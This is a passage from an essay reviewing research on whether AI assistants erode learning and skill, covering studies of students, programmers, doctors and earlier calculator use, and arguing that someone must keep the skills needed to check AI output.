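An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that pupils often asked the ordinary chatbot for solutions and copied them, which resembles cognitive surrender. With the guarded version, they more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves. Those who copied didn't think they had learned less. In Guest's terms, this is displacement, but the study covered only one school and held the exam straight after practice, so it can't show how long the gap lasts.

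Some evidence suggests a lasting effect. *PAUSE* (2026) analyzes 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Students' habits may have changed for other reasons over those years, so Bastani and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about the cause.

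Adults at work can also miss out on learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 Python programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant for explanations or finished code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test than those without it, and they weren't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. During the tasks, a typical programmer without AI had run into three errors and had to work out how to fix them, while a typical programmer with AI had run into one.

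Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
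| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people who asked the AI for explanations averaged about 69 per cent, and the other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. The overall gap implies that programmers without AI averaged roughly 66 per cent, so those who used AI to understand the code learned about as much as those without it.

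These groups are tiny, however, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Everyone also received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would soon need it at work.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar difference among 55 students. Those who had worked without AI did better on a quiz about the material, both immediately and 48 hours later. By then, 41 per cent of the AI users couldn't recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 per cent of the others. But on one task the students without AI worked for nearly twice as long, which may be why they remembered more. Time is a less likely explanation for Shen and Tamkin's result, because their two groups took about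 the same time.

The best-known study of this kind, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), is also one of the weakest. Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to a summary in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays, and remained less engaged when they later wrote without it. Only 18 people took part in that later session. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in a published comment that the results could be interpreted more conservatively.

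We would also expect weaker connectivity during assisted writing if people were simply doing less of the work, so it doesn't show that they had become worse writers. A better test would be to have independent readers compare essays that a much larger group wrote unaided before and after several months of using ChatGPT.

### Tutors and calculators

AI can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the people given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none, but the difference in learning between the ChatGPT and tutor groups was not statistically significant.

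Long before chatbots, when pocket calculators became cheap, schools had to ask whether a machine would help or harm learning. Hembree and Dessart's 1986 review of 79 studies found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average pupils often improved. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Aimee Ellington's 2003 review of 54 studies found that calculator use didn't hinder pupils' skills, even on tests that didn't allow calculators.

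These studies suggest that a new tool doesn't always harm pupils' thinking. But the pupils usually learned arithmetic as well as using calculators, and they still had to choose which sum to do. A chatbot can read the question, choose the method and write out the working, which leaves much less for the pupil to practise.

### What goes with gain or loss

The good and bad results differ most clearly in whether people still had to do the thinking they were supposed to learn. Pupils who copied solutions learned less, while those with the guarded chatbot did not learn less. Physical effort alone didn't help in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where people who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

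Explanations help only if people think about them. Bainbridge wondered whether a display might present information so well that an operator could take it in without thinking and learn little about the plant. A chatbot's clear explanation might have the same drawback, because a student can follow every step without being able to produce any of them.

Beginners have more to lose from being given finished answers, but someone can be a beginner at one task and an expert at others. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers with more than seven years' experience also averaged lower quiz scores with AI, because Trio was new to them. By contrast, the detection tool helped less experienced doctors in Norway, who still had to steer the camera and examine each spot it marked.

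Learners' habits also seem to matter. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students’ Higher-Order Thinking?*, a review of 29 experiments and similar studies, found that AI improved reasoning by 0.86 standard deviations among students who were good at managing their own learning, and by 0.28 among those who weren't. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that the effect on learning didn't differ significantly between types of task, AI platforms or model versions. A school that only buys a better chatbot may therefore widen the gap between its students without much helping those who are worse at managing their learning.

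### Whether people still need the skill

Even if people lose a skill, they may not need it any more. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and this does them no harm, because a calculator gives the same answers faster and they can check it with another calculator. The hours they once spent on slide rules can go to something more useful.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to colonoscopy in a letter about the Polish study. They call the process "skill reallocation". A doctor who relies on AI to spot polyps might spend more of her attention on inspecting the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They don't consider this harmful unless hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

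The argument is sound, but the Polish clinics didn't meet its conditions. Doctors there still did almost half of their examinations without the tool, and they found no more adenomas with it than they had before. They had no clear gain to offset the loss, unlike the hypothetical doctor whose accuracy rose from 80 to 90 per cent with her tool.

A skill that a tool has replaced may also still matter because other abilities depend on it, as algebra depends on arithmetic. A programmer may no longer need to write routine code by hand, but writing and fixing it may be how she learns to recognise a badly designed program. In the model of the woman designing a chair, a small fall in γ, her chance of noticing a possible improvement, could cancel a large gain in speed.

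People who haven't learned a skill may be poor judges of whether they need it. The Turkish pupils who copied answers didn't notice that they had learned less. Some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers did notice, and wished they had paid more attention, but they had just taken a quiz that exposed the gaps in their knowledge. At work, they might not discover those gaps until their code failed.

### Who checks the machine

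Even if most people no longer need a skill, somebody may still need it to notice when the machine is wrong. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models this problem by distinguishing what a person can do unaided from her "cognitive debt", the work she has produced with AI but couldn't reproduce, verify or correct alone. She can clear the debt by practising without AI. The debt can grow even if her abilities never decline, because she may take on harder and harder work that she can't check.

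For some tasks, another machine can check the work, as computers do for proofs written in Lean. But someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant to prove. In other tasks, a second AI may miss the same errors as the first, just as a doctor and a tool can both be misled by the same sign. Bainbridge also raised the problem of using machines to check machines when she asked who would notice that an alarm system had stopped working.

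Even if people have to do the checking, not all of them need the skill. A hospital could have just a few doctors keep practicing without the tool, as long as they are available when it fails. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off.

Based on the Polish figures, doctors who practiced on real patients without the tool would find adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 examinations than they would with it. Practicing on recorded examinations would avoid this, but it wouldn't train doctors to steer the camera, and the recordings could include only growths that somebody had already found.

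Producing new experts is harder than keeping existing ones in practice. Many of the people who now check AI's work learned to do that work by hand, as Bainbridge's operators had. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, as the payroll studies suggest some have, fewer people will get that experience. Each firm may save money by leaving the training to others and still expect to hire an experienced checker in ten years.
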